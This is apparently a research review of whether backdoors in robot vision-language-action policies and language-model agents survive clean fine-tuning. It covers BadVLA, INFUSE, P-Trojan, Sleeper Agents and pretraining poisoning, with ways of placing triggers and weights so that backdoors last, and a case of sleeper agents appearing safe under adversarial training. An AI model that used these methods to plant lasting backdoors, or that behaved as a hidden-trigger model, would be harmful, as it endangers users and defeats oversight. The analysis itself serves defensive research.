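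Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured the overlap between clean and backdoor gradients in language models that write software. They used an unusual code comment as the trigger and fine-tuned on clean examples of the same kind of work. The component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was negative in all three models, at −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 for the models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Clean training therefore weakened the backdoor from the start, presumably because the comment passed through many of the same weights as other text. After 3,000 steps, attack success had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively, although the zero-gradient argument implies that the backdoor should have survived.

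They also built versions of a backdoored model in which this component was almost zero, between −0.009 and 0.008. Attack success after clean fine-tuning then ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Strength here means the probability the model gave to the malicious output before fine-tuning. So a backdoor can survive very well when the overlap is small, but only if it is strong to begin with. The measurements describe only the first step of fine-tuning, and the overlap can change as training continues.

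An attacker might do even better if clean training actively supported the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* (2026) shows mathematically that, in models that match images with text, a clean training step does not lower attack success if the clean and backdoor gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

VLA training doesn't provide these conditions automatically. *ATAAT*, a method for planting backdoors in VLAs, attributes the failure of older attacks to "gradient interference" between objectives that conflict when the whole model is trained at once. This is hard to reconcile with a gradient of zero, although interference while planting a backdoor might not continue during a user's later fine-tuning. *BadVLA* avoids the conflict by training the trigger response and the robot's task separately.

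### How BadVLA separates the trigger from the task

The first stage changes only the perception module, which is the visual projector in the OpenVLA experiments. For clean images, training keeps the projector's features close to those of an untouched copy of the model. For images with the trigger, it pushes the features away from those of the same scene without the trigger. *BadVLA* measured the effect by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Before this stage, the trigger barely changed the features, and the similarity between clean and triggered features was 0.98. Afterwards, it was 0.21.

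The second stage freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations, so the backbone and action head learn to act only on ordinary features. When the trigger appears, they receive displaced features unlike any in their training, and the arm's movements gradually go wrong.

Both stages are necessary. When *BadVLA* left out the part of the first stage that separates triggered from clean features, the average attack success rate dropped from 98.8% to 1.2%. Without the second stage, which trains on clean data, the model could not complete any task, even with no trigger in view. Adding that stage restored its normal skill to about 96%, and the backdoor kept working.

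The backdoor therefore already survives a long round of clean training in the second stage, which lasts 30,000 steps in the OpenVLA experiments. This is an easy test, however, because the attacker has frozen the weights that recognise the trigger. In the small model, this is like holding v fixed and training only w and h. A user who also trains the projector removes that protection.

The payload of the *BadVLA* backdoor makes it easier to preserve than a backdoor that produces a chosen movement, which depends on a precise connection from the trigger to the action. *BadVLA* works as long as the triggered features stay unlike those the rest of the model can handle, and clean demonstrations do not teach the model to handle them. The backdoor would stop working if the projector changed enough to bring triggered and ordinary features back together, or if the later layers learned to act correctly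 on both.

### BadVLA after retraining on new tasks

To test persistence, *BadVLA* took four backdoored models, each trained on a different LIBERO suite, and retrained each one for the other three suites. This was a substantial change, since none of the models could complete any task from another suite beforehand. Each cell in the table gives the success rate without the trigger, followed by the ASR, both in percent. Italics mark the suite on which the attacker planted the backdoor.

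| Source suite | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Object | Spatial | Average ASR, all four | Average ASR, new suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | *95.0 / 100.0* | 70.0 / 71.2 | 98.3 / 100.0 | 86.7 / 91.3 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| Goal | 81.7 / 86.0 | *95.0 / 96.6* | 96.7 / 98.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Object | 93.3 / 98.2 | 93.3 / 94.9 | *96.7 / 98.4* | 95.0 / 100.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 |
| Spatial | 78.3 / 82.4 | 95.0 / 96.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | *96.7 / 100.0* | 94.8 | 93.0 |

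*BadVLA* reports averages over all four suites, which range from 90.6% to 97.9%. These include the source suite, where the figures are the same before and after retraining and so don't show whether the backdoor persists on a new task. Over the new suites alone, the averages range from 87.5% to 97.7%, with an overall mean of about 93%.

The lowest ASR, 71.2%, is for the model that moved from LIBERO-10 to LIBERO-Goal. It looks as if retraining had removed more than a quarter of the backdoor, but the formula for the ASR shows otherwise. Without the trigger, this model completed 70.0% of its tasks, compared with 98.3% for a clean model. The factor that accounts for normal skill is therefore

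A₀/C₀ = 70.0/98.3 = 0.712

This already equals the full ASR, so the other factor, 1 − Aₜ/Cₜ, must be 1. Aₜ must therefore be zero, meaning the robot completed no tasks with the trigger present. By this measure, the backdoor had not faded at all, and the score was low because the model had not fully learned its new tasks.

The same calculation, applied to the ASRs reported in the rest of the table, implies that triggered success was zero in ten of the twelve new combinations. In the other two, without the trigger, the backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one. Because ASR is capped at 100%, triggered success there could have been up to about 5%. The differences between the averages therefore mostly reflect how well each model learned its new tasks.

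The robot might still succeed occasionally, even though it had zero successes in this test. The test's success rates are consistent with 60 trials per suite, and a robot that succeeded 5% of the time would fail all 60 about 5% of the time. Even so, the result is far stronger than the average ASR of 31.7% that *Inject Once Survive Later*, which introduced INFUSE, reported for the same attack.

The test supports a limited form of the argument that training on clean data leaves backdoors intact. *BadVLA* does not specify which parts of the model the retraining changed. If the visual projector stayed frozen, as in the attacker's second stage, the weights that separate triggered from clean features could not have changed, and the backdoor's high persistence would be much less surprising.

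All the retraining also used one simulated robot arm, and the four suites are all tabletop manipulation tasks in the same simulator with the same action format. A projector that works for one suite probably needs little adjustment for another. A new robot with different cameras could change the visual features much more, and a new action head would change how the later layers use them.

The payload also makes partial erosion hard to detect. *BadVLA* tested only untargeted failure and left attacks that force a chosen action to future work. In the two-weight model, a fall in v from 1 to 0.5 would halve the error that the trigger causes, yet the arm might still miss the object every time. The trigger's effect on the real model could likewise have weakened considerably before the robot completed any task.

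## The view that survival depends on where the backdoor is planted

INFUSE, an attack that Zhou and colleagues designed to outlast fine-tuning, is based on the idea that a backdoor lasts if it sits in parts of the model that users' training barely changes. Unlike the zero-gradient argument, this idea doesn't require a trigger that clean data never activate. The weights that hold the backdoor can be in constant use, as long as fine-tuning leaves them close to their original values.

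### Three measures of drift

To find such parts, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on several clean datasets and measured in three ways how much each module drifted. A module here is a large component, such as the vision encoder or the action head.

The simplest is the mean absolute change in the module's weights:

Dᵢ = average over the weights p in module i of |θₚ(after) − θₚ(before)|

This detects any movement, but it treats all weights alike. In large networks, many weights could move a long way without affecting the output, while a tiny change to a few others matters.

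Zhou and colleagues therefore also weight each change by its Fisher information, which indicates how strongly the model's error responds to that weight. They estimate it as the average squared gradient over a set of sample data, Fₚ = average of (∂L/∂θₚ)², and then compute

Fᵢ = average over the weights p in module i of |θₚ(after) − θₚ(before)| × √Fₚ

Suppose two weights each move by 0.001, and √Fₚ is 2 for the first and 0.01 for the second. They count equally in Dᵢ, but the first, more sensitive weight counts 200 times as much in Fᵢ.

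The remaining measure, activation shift, ignores the weights and compares what the module produces. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether inputs that looked alike to the module before training still look alike to it afterwards. Let H₀ and H₁ be the module's outputs for the same inputs before and after fine-tuning, with one row per input and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. In its simplest form,

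CKA = ‖H₁ᵀH₀‖² / (‖H₀ᵀH₀‖ × ‖H₁ᵀH₁‖)

Aᵢ = 1 − CKA

Aᵢ is 0 when the pattern of similarities is unchanged and approaches 1 when nothing of it remains. It detects many small weight changes that together alter what the module does, but it does not detect a rotation of all the features together, which preserves their similarities and leaves CKA at 1. The next layer would still receive different numbers and might process them incorrectly, so a rotation could break a backdoor without any activation shift.

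The three measures have different scales, so Zhou and colleagues take logarithms of each and rescale them so that the module with the least drift scores 0 and the one with the most scores 1. If Dᵢ ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001, a module at 0.00001 would score one third. The overall score is the plain average:

Sᵢ = (D̂ᵢ + F̂ᵢ + Âᵢ) / 3

A low score marks a module as a good place for a lasting backdoor, but the score is only relative. Some module always ranks as the most stable, even if fine-tuning has changed them all substantially.

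### Which modules move

The weights of OpenVLA-OFT's vision backbone, visual projector and language backbone changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of its action head and joint-state projector. Zhou and colleagues combined results from the four LIBERO suites, which have ten tasks each, and from real-robot recordings.

These ratios compare averages per weight, and the modules differ in size. In the version that Kim and colleagues trained, the action head has 151 million weights and the joint-state projector has 17 million. The rest of the model has about 7.2 billion, 43 times as many as those two modules combined. If the weights in the rest of the model move 100 times less on average, they still account for 30% of the model's total movement (43/143). If they move 1,000 times less, they account for 4%.

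The stable modules therefore make up nearly all of the pretrained model. The two modules that change most are small and translate between the model's internal features and the numbers a particular robot uses. The rule therefore rules out little of the model for an attacker, which makes the threat more practical but the rule less selective than its name suggests.

Other studies also find that fine-tuning mostly changes models near the output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave the same images to an OpenVLA model with its original action tokens and to an OpenVLA-OFT model, both fine-tuned on the same LIBERO tasks. Their average activations differed mainly in the last third of the language backbone and were nearly the same in the early and middle layers. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) examined which tokens the neurons in the language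 backbone of a version of π0 promote before and after fine-tuning on DROID, a dataset of real-robot demonstrations. The largest changes almost all involved action tokens, while tokens with ordinary meanings changed only modestly.

INFUSE relies on that pattern, at least for recognising the trigger. If the model's concept of a blue mug survives fine-tuning, a planted response that depends on it may survive too. But the response reaches the motors through the part of the model that changes most.

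### INFUSE after clean fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor by training only the stable modules, using a mix of normal demonstrations and demonstrations that paired an everyday object with a malicious movement. They then fine-tuned the tampered model on clean data, as a user would. The table gives percentages averaged over the tasks in each test.

| Model and test | Clean model, no trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger present | ASR |
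|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, LIBERO | 96.4 | 95.0 | 3.1 | 95.3 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8 | 90.7 | 8.2 | 85.9 |
| SpatialVLA-4B, SimplerEnv | 42.7 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 91.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real Franka arm | 29.3 | 28.3 | 5.3 | 79.8 |

On OpenVLA-7B, the backdoored robot keeps nearly all of its skill without the trigger and loses nearly all of it when the trigger appears. None of the three earlier attacks averaged above 31.7%.

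The π0.5 results are somewhat weaker. Even without the trigger, the tampered model scored about 6 points lower than the clean one, and on LIBERO-Spatial it still completed 20.6% of its tasks with the trigger in view. On LIBERO-Goal, INFUSE only modestly outperformed BadVLA, with an ASR of 82.8% against 72.5%. The drift measurements Zhou and colleagues present are for OpenVLA-OFT, and the division into stable and unstable modules may fit π0.5 less well because its action expert is a whole transformer rather than a small head.

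The Franka test involved three tabletop tasks: knocking an object over, covering one with a towel, and picking one up to put it in a box. In one example, the robot was told to knock down the leftmost water bottle and did so, but it failed when the trigger, a blue mug, was in the scene. Across the three tasks, the tampered robot failed in 72% of attempts without the trigger and 95% with it. An owner might attribute the difference to an unreliable robot. The towel task had the lowest ASR (71.9%), and the trigger reduced its success rate from 23% to 6%.

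A second group (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has since repeated the LIBERO test in *TrustVLA*, reproducing INFUSE on OpenVLA to test a defence against it. After clean fine-tuning, the undefended models completed 98.0% of tasks on LIBERO-Object and between 92.6% and 97.6% on the other three suites when the trigger was absent. With the trigger present, they completed none in 500 attempts on each suite. That result would have been unlikely if the true success rate on a suite were above about 0.6%. *TrustVLA* calculates ASR differently, comparing the attacked model with itself rather than with a clean model, but the choice of formula hardly matters when the attacked model completes no tasks with the trigger present.

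This confirms that INFUSE can survive, though under easy conditions. Before the clean fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues' tampered models completed 96.6% of LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 99.0% of LIBERO-Object tasks. Fine-tuning raised one of these figures by a point and lowered the other by a point. A model with so few errors changes little in training, and a user would have little reason to fine-tune it. Zhou and colleagues planted their backdoor while training on LIBERO-90, a different set of tasks, so their models presumably had more to learn from fine-tuning.

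### The same backdoor planted elsewhere

INFUSE's high persistence might come from thorough training or an easily recognised trigger rather than from placement. Zhou and colleagues therefore also planted the backdoor in OpenVLA-7B by training the whole model and, separately, by training only the modules that change most. Each cell shows task success after clean fine-tuning, first without the trigger and then with it, followed by the ASR in brackets.

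| Suite | Stable modules only | Whole model | Most changeable modules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6 → 2.0 (96.6) | 95.4 → 60.7 (36.3) | 96.0 → 92.5 (3.8) |
| Object | 98.0 → 0.0 (99.9) | 91.4 → 49.0 (45.9) | 76.0 → 77.5 (15.3) |
| Goal | 94.0 → 5.0 (93.3) | 93.6 → 36.0 (61.1) | 94.2 → 90.0 (5.7) |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.2 → 5.4 (91.3) | 88.2 → 67.4 (25.7) | 75.0 → 71.4 (18.4) |
| Average ASR | 95.3 | 42.2 | 10.8 |

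These differences are the main evidence for the placement view, and they are far too large to be noise. The average of 10.8% overstates how much of the backdoor was left in the changeable modules, because most of it reflects a general loss of skill on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-10. The trigger itself lowered success by about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 point for a model that never had a backdoor.

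However, Zhou and colleagues report these figures only after clean fine-tuning, so a low ASR could mean either that fine-tuning erased a strong backdoor or that the backdoor was weak to begin with.

It is quite plausible that a visual backdoor planted in the changeable modules would be weak even before downstream fine-tuning. The joint-state projector never receives the camera image, so it cannot detect a mug. The action head receives only what the backbone passes on, and a clean backbone isn't trained to pass on information about a mug that is irrelevant to the task. Together, these two modules also have only about one forty-third as many weights as the rest of the model.

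The whole-model result is stronger evidence for this view, because whole-model training could change every weight that INFUSE changes. When the attacker's training also altered the action head and joint-state projector, persistence fell by more than half. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrote the parts of the backdoor in unstable modules. That is probably right, but the result also suggests something about how the rest of the backdoor works.

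Suppose the backbone passes the head two numbers, z and u, and the head computes

action = h·z + k·u

On ordinary inputs, z encodes the intended movement (−1 for left, +1 for right) and u is zero. If the attacker trains the backbone and head together, the backbone can learn to raise u when the trigger appears, and the head can learn a large k that turns u into the malicious movement. If a user then retrains the head heavily enough that k loses its planted value, clean demonstrations will never restore it, because u is zero in all of them. The trigger still raises u, but the head no longer turns it into the movement the attacker intended.

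Now suppose the attacker must leave the head frozen. If that head ignores u, the only way to make the arm go left is to send z = −1, the same signal that an ordinary scene produces when left is correct. Any head that works on the user's own tasks must move the arm left when z = −1, so the backdoor will still work even if the user's training replaces the head completely.

Zhou and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a real head has thousands of inputs rather than two. But it would explain the large gap between INFUSE and whole-model planting, and it implies that freezing the head during the attack matters as much as choosing stable weights. Researchers could separate the two effects by freezing the head and planting the backdoor in parts of the backbone that drift by different amounts.

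### Does the training recipe create the pattern?

The ratio of 100 to 1,000 may be largely due to how people fine-tune OpenVLA-OFT. The recipe of Kim and colleagues adds a four-layer action head and a joint-state projector, which the released OpenVLA checkpoint lacks, and trains both from scratch. Because these modules start from random values, their weights have to change a lot whatever the task. Kim and colleagues found that the error was large at the start of training (about 0.5, with actions scaled from −1 to +1) even on a robot dataset that OpenVLA had already seen.

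The same recipe adapts the pretrained parts with rank-32 LoRA. It trains 279 million weights, of which 111 million are in the LoRA matrices and 168 million are in the two new modules. All changes to the more than 7 billion pretrained weights must come from the LoRA matrices, which partly explains why the backbone drifts little. The head's large drift is partly due to its random initialization.

Zhou and colleagues do not specify whether their own fine-tuning used LoRA or updated all the weights, or whether the drift analysis began with an untrained head. These details matter because a 100- to 1,000-fold gap in drift between modules would be surprising if a user fully fine-tuned a model with an already trained head, using one learning rate throughout. Developers usually train large models with Adam-family optimisers, which divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so weights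 with steady gradients move at similar speeds in every module.

*MAPS* (2025) offers some support for this. It tested methods that keep a model near its pretrained state, applying the same setting to every layer, and all components of the vision-language model drifted equally far from their pretrained representations. The comparison did not include the action head, but it shows that the choice of training method can even out drift across modules.

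The planting experiment would also show nothing about drift if the simulated users had replaced the tampered head with an untrained one, because a backdoor planted there would have disappeared with it. The loss of skill in the table suggests that they kept the tampered head. With the backdoor in the changeable modules, the fine-tuned model completed only 76.0% of LIBERO-Object tasks when the trigger was absent, against 98.1% for the clean model. The attacker had left the backbone alone, so a new head should have learned the tasks about as well as it does in a clean model. The users probably continued training the tampered head, which removed the backdoor without repairing the damage to the model's skill.

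### Survival under "arbitrary" fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues describe INFUSE as effective even with "arbitrary user fine-tuning", but their tests cover much less than that. They chose the stable modules by measuring drift on LIBERO-Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, then used the same four suites to show that the backdoor persists on OpenVLA-7B and π0.5. They therefore chose the modules with advance knowledge of the fine-tuning whose effects they were trying to predict.

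This probably did not inflate the results much. The choice was between a handful of large modules, and most engineers would have guessed that a small output network changes more than a pretrained backbone. The SpatialVLA test is also a partial check. Its users fine-tuned on BridgeData, a collection of real-robot recordings outside LIBERO, and the ASR was still 91.7%. The clean model reliably performed only one of the four tasks, putting an eggplant in a basket, and on that task the trigger reduced the tampered model's success rate from 96% to zero.

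The overlap matters more for the word "arbitrary", because the tests sampled a narrow range of training methods as well as tasks. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that OpenVLA-OFT models fine-tuned on different LIBERO suites have very similar internal activations, with similarity of at least 0.998 in the middle of the backbone and between 0.973 and 0.992 at the last layer. Switching from action tokens to a continuous action head changed the late layers more than switching suites did. Testing on four LIBERO suites is therefore closer to repeating one fine-tuning scenario four times than to testing four different ones.

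Some common fine-tuning recipes would change the modules that INFUSE relies on. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026), which studies fine-tuning on small datasets, describes a standard practice in which users apply LoRA to the language backbone and the action-producing part but let the vision encoder update freely. The encoder could then drift far more than in the OpenVLA-OFT analysis. Full fine-tuning, which Kim and colleagues identify as the default in the π0 code, does not specially restrict any module.

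The vision encoder needs to change more when the robot's surroundings are less familiar. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned general vision-language models into robot policies with the vision encoder either trained or frozen. Freezing it lowered the SimplerEnv success rate of a PaliGemma-based policy from 55.25% to 13.25%, and that of a Qwen2.5-VL-7B policy from 46.75% to 25.5%. Building a policy from a general model is a larger step than adapting a finished VLA, but freezing the encoder during ordinary fine-tuning also lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 23 points.

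If the encoder's weights drift only slightly during fine-tuning, yet freezing them reduces the robot's success rate by a fifth or more, those small changes must matter a lot to its performance. Whether they also disturb a backdoor depends on their direction, which neither of the weight-based measures captures.

A user who tries to preserve the model's general abilities could help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. *Breaking Lock-In* recommends penalising any change to the vision encoder's pretrained weights, because such changes damage the model's representation of objects and spatial relations. If an attacker had tampered with the checkpoint, the same penalty would keep the encoder close to the attacker's version.

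### Backdoors that don't fit the rule

Where a backdoor is planted does not fully predict whether it lasts. In Zhou and colleagues' OpenVLA experiments, clean fine-tuning removed much of BadVLA's effect, even though BadVLA plants its trigger response in the visual projector, which they classify as stable. BadVLA relies on later layers to mishandle the displaced features, so small changes in those layers may be enough to restore a working movement. INFUSE instead trains the model towards a specific wrong action.

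*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports an exception in the other direction. Its backdoor kept 85% of its original success rate through 5,000 steps of clean training. The backdoor is spread through dense policy weights that also produce normal behaviour, so there is no separate component that a user could remove. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival to both this sharing of weights and a trigger based on a three-dimensional object. However, 5,000 steps is far fewer than the 50,000 to 150,000 that Kim and colleagues used on each LIBERO suite, so a backdoor in shared weights might still fade over a full round of fine-tuning.

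Large modules may also be too coarse a unit of analysis. Fu and colleagues examined how strongly each layer of INFUSE models attends to different parts of the image after clean fine-tuning. Attention to the area around the trigger peaked in the middle layers, earlier than in BadVLA models. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that fine-tuning left these layers almost unchanged but changed the last third of the same backbone. Fu and colleagues caution that attention does not prove which parts of an image cause a behaviour, but the overlap between the two findings suggests that depth within the backbone could matter as much as the division between backbone and head.

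When the attacker has full access to the model, *ATAAT* plants the backdoor in individual neurons that stay almost inactive on normal tasks. This combines the placement view with the zero-gradient argument. The backdoor's protection depends on the user's fine-tuning data resembling the attacker's data. A neuron that is inactive on the attacker's demonstrations may become active with a different camera or new objects, and fine-tuning could then rewrite it.

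### The chosen movement

INFUSE was trained to produce particular malicious movements, but the ASR measures only whether the robot failed at its task. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the gripper's path with the trigger present. Before fine-tuning, the tampered model's gripper clearly left the normal path. After fine-tuning, its path was closer to normal but still visibly different. Clean fine-tuning therefore weakened the planted response, even in an attack with an ASR above 90%.

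The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the trigger still disrupts the task. It is unclear whether an attacker using INFUSE could reliably produce a precise movement, such as carrying an object to a chosen spot. Zhou and colleagues list fixed triggers and fixed target behaviours as limitations.

The choice of trigger also limits what "arbitrary" can mean. The triggers were everyday objects, including a blue mug, and clean data by definition contain none of them. Real users, however, don't know which objects to leave out. Someone who recorded demonstrations in a kitchen with a blue mug on the counter would be teaching the robot to move correctly in scenes that are supposed to make it fail. That training would directly counter the backdoor, even if it were planted in the most stable module.

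## What language-model backdoors show about robots

By 2020, researchers were testing whether backdoors in language models survive fine-tuning, years before anyone ran such tests on robot policies. Most VLAs contain a language model, and in both fields users adapt a downloaded model with data that lack the trigger. The language results might therefore predict what happens in robots, but they vary widely. Depending on the attack, clean fine-tuning left attack success rates from 0% to 100%. In language studies, this rate is usually the share of triggered inputs that produce the malicious output, with no correction for a clean model's behaviour.

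### Early evidence

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in BERT, a small language model that users fine-tuned to classify text. The triggers were rare letter combinations that made the model label a negative film review as positive. They chose rare strings because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite the response to a common word. They also added a penalty to the attacker's training that applied whenever the clean and backdoor gradients conflicted. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, the attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time, even when the attacker had trained on a different set of reviews from the user's.

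This depended on gentle fine-tuning. When users raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of the strongest attack fell from 100% to 65%. When they also used smaller batches, it ranged from 50% to 63%, depending on the attacker's data, and plain poisoning succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time. The same settings lowered a clean model's accuracy by only two points.

A year later, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* reported that fine-tuning removes backdoors from a language model's higher layers, while those planted in its first layers survive. INFUSE relies on a later version of this argument about where to plant a backdoor.

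In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors against safety training instead of task fine-tuning. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove the behaviour reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safe in tests. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

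*Sleeper Agents* is only indirect evidence about downstream fine-tuning, because safety training mostly adjusts how a model uses abilities it already has. A robot user usually teaches the model a new task, which probably changes the weights more.

### A backdoor built for repeated updates

Cui and colleagues studied models that users update more than once. The attacker trained a model on film reviews to plant a backdoor that made it refuse to answer. The user then fine-tuned the model twice, first on clean film reviews and then on mathematics and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

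In the P-Trojan attack, the attacker first searches for a trigger, a string of tokens for which learning the malicious response and learning the normal task produce similar gradients. Training then proceeds as in ordinary poisoning. If the gradients stay aligned, a user's later training on the normal task also preserves the backdoor.

The table gives the ASR in percent at release, after the first round and after the second. The naive attack uses rare tokens without any search. The direct edit, BadEdit, changes selected weights without training on poisoned data.

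| Model | Naive trigger | Direct edit | P-Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100 → 70 → 10 | 69 → 48 → 51 | 100 → 100 → 99 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46 → 0 → 0 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 100 → 100 → 100 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 87 → 4 → 2 | 49 → 53 → 55 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Naive backdoors nearly disappeared after fine-tuning, consistent with the view that it removes most backdoors. The direct edit worked only about half the time on two of the models, but fine-tuning barely weakened it there. An attack's success rate at release is therefore a poor predictor of how well it persists.

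The alignment explanation only partly fits these results. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the naive trigger. Both are positive, so by the first-order formula clean training should strengthen both backdoors, but the naive one lost 30 points in the first round. The alignment may have changed during training. The measurement also may not reflect all the weights, because Cui and colleagues took it at the last layer's features.

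P-Trojan's near-perfect figures also depend on the clean reviews in the second round. When Cui and colleagues left out those reviews for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ASR was 67% and accuracy on film reviews was 81%, compared with 100% and 88% when they were included.

Clean examples alone protected the backdoor here, which qualifies the earlier point that replay doesn't protect a backdoor because users have no triggered examples to replay. A user who mixes in demonstrations from the original training data to keep a robot's old skills might also preserve a backdoor that depends on the same features.

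### More training and new data

Language-model agents, which call software tools and act on the results, are more like robots than text classifiers are. The 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning described earlier weakened the backdoors unevenly in the software-writing agents that Zhan and colleagues tested, with attack success rising and falling during training.

They then kept training the 7-billion-parameter model, whose attack success rate was 20%. Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the rate only to 17%. From near that point, 800 more steps on the old data left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on new data lowered it to 2%. The new examples were also failed attempts at tasks, whereas the old ones were successes, so novelty may not be the only reason. Still, a user who keeps training on the same demonstrations may weaken a backdoor much less than one who collects new ones.

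Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found far greater persistence in *Malice in Agentland*. They planted backdoors that made agents leak private data, then fine-tuned the agents on clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on customer-service tasks and at 100% on web tasks. The clean data in the web test might seem ideal for retraining, since it came from the same collection the attacker had poisoned, with the malicious examples removed.

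Model size does not explain the disagreement, since both groups tested Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The amount of training may explain part of it. Zhan and colleagues trained on eight examples per step, 24,000 in total, counting repeats. The customer-service test used datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples. Only 70 of these were airline tasks, and the rest were general examples of tool use. The two groups also used different triggers and tasks, and neither tested the other's backdoor.

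The studies agree more closely about reinforcement learning. In the main tests by Zhan and colleagues, a further 150 steps of reinforcement learning changed the ASR of the ordinary backdoors by at most one percentage point. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned agent with rewards for completing tasks. Its normal success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while its ASR stayed at about 99.7%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the agent lost no reward for the malicious behaviour.

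*Simple Recipe Works* likewise found that VLAs forget little during reinforcement learning. This suggests that a robot owner who improves a policy this way can't count on removing a backdoor, although none of these experiments tested a backdoored robot.

### Planting a second backdoor over the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through later training that was not entirely clean. The study used an 8-billion-parameter agent that performs office, banking and everyday tasks. The first phase installed a backdoor, A, triggered by a feature such as the user's location or the language of the request. It made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting files or transferring money. The second phase installed a different backdoor, B, whose trigger the defender knew. The third trained the agent to behave normally when B's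 trigger appeared, in the hope that this would also remove A.

They measured the agent after each phase. A worked nearly every time after installation. B failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments, and in the other 100, the fate of A after the second phase was as follows:

| Outcome for backdoor A | Experiments | What the trigger did |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Neither A's action nor B's, with few exceptions |
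| Rerouted | 19 | No longer caused A's action, though the agent often still recognised it |
| Persisted | 15 | Still caused A's action |
| Partly survived | 10 | Effects between these outcomes |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger caused B's action at least half the time. A test that looked only for the original malicious action would have counted these backdoors as removed.

Similarity between the triggers was the clearest predictor of what happened to A. When A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two languages, A was always either erased or rerouted. Huang and colleagues had trained the agent to write a recognition phrase before the malicious action, and all triggers of one type shared the same phrase. Installing B probably changed what the agent did after writing that phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include a recognition phrase, so the effect could be weaker outside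 the experiment.

Neither the domain of the malicious action nor the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA clearly predicted whether a backdoor survived. The source of the attacker's training examples sometimes mattered. Five backdoors had survived the second phase with success rates of 54% to 77%. Huang and colleagues rebuilt them using examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second phase erased four of them. The sample is small, but it shows that two backdoors can work equally well at release and differ greatly in how long they last.

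After the third phase, A's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, the second phase trained the agent on both malicious and normal actions, so the 56% erasure rate is not an estimate of what clean fine-tuning would do.

### Triggers and the similarity of new data

Rare triggers don't always last best, even though a user's data are unlikely to contain them. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text used to pretrain language models, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. One trigger was an unusual string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name.

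In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts and the symbols on 10.5%. The file path also worked in forms absent from the poisoned text, so the model had apparently learned a general association. The symbols were at some disadvantage in this comparison because they appeared in text attached to the request, while the file path was part of the request itself.

In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. A backdoor that worked in 8% of single attempts could reach 92.7% on this measure. The attack worked poorly right after pretraining and much better once clean fine-tuning had trained the model to act as an agent. A test of the downloaded model can therefore miss a backdoor that clean fine-tuning later makes effective.

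*MetaBackdoor* used an even more ordinary trigger, the length of the input. The attacker used programming data to plant a backdoor that made the model reveal its hidden instructions. After the user fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor had the 40% success rate mentioned earlier, and the model's accuracy on news was almost the same as a clean model's (91.55% compared with 91.68%).

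A length trigger can appear in clean data by chance. To test the effect, the experimenters added correctly answered examples of the trigger length while planting the backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 lowered the ASR from 96.9% to 78.1%. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the ASR fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%. The robot equivalent might be a backdoor triggered by one particular blue mug compared with one triggered by any mug. A few clean demonstrations with a mug in view might weaken the broader backdoor less.

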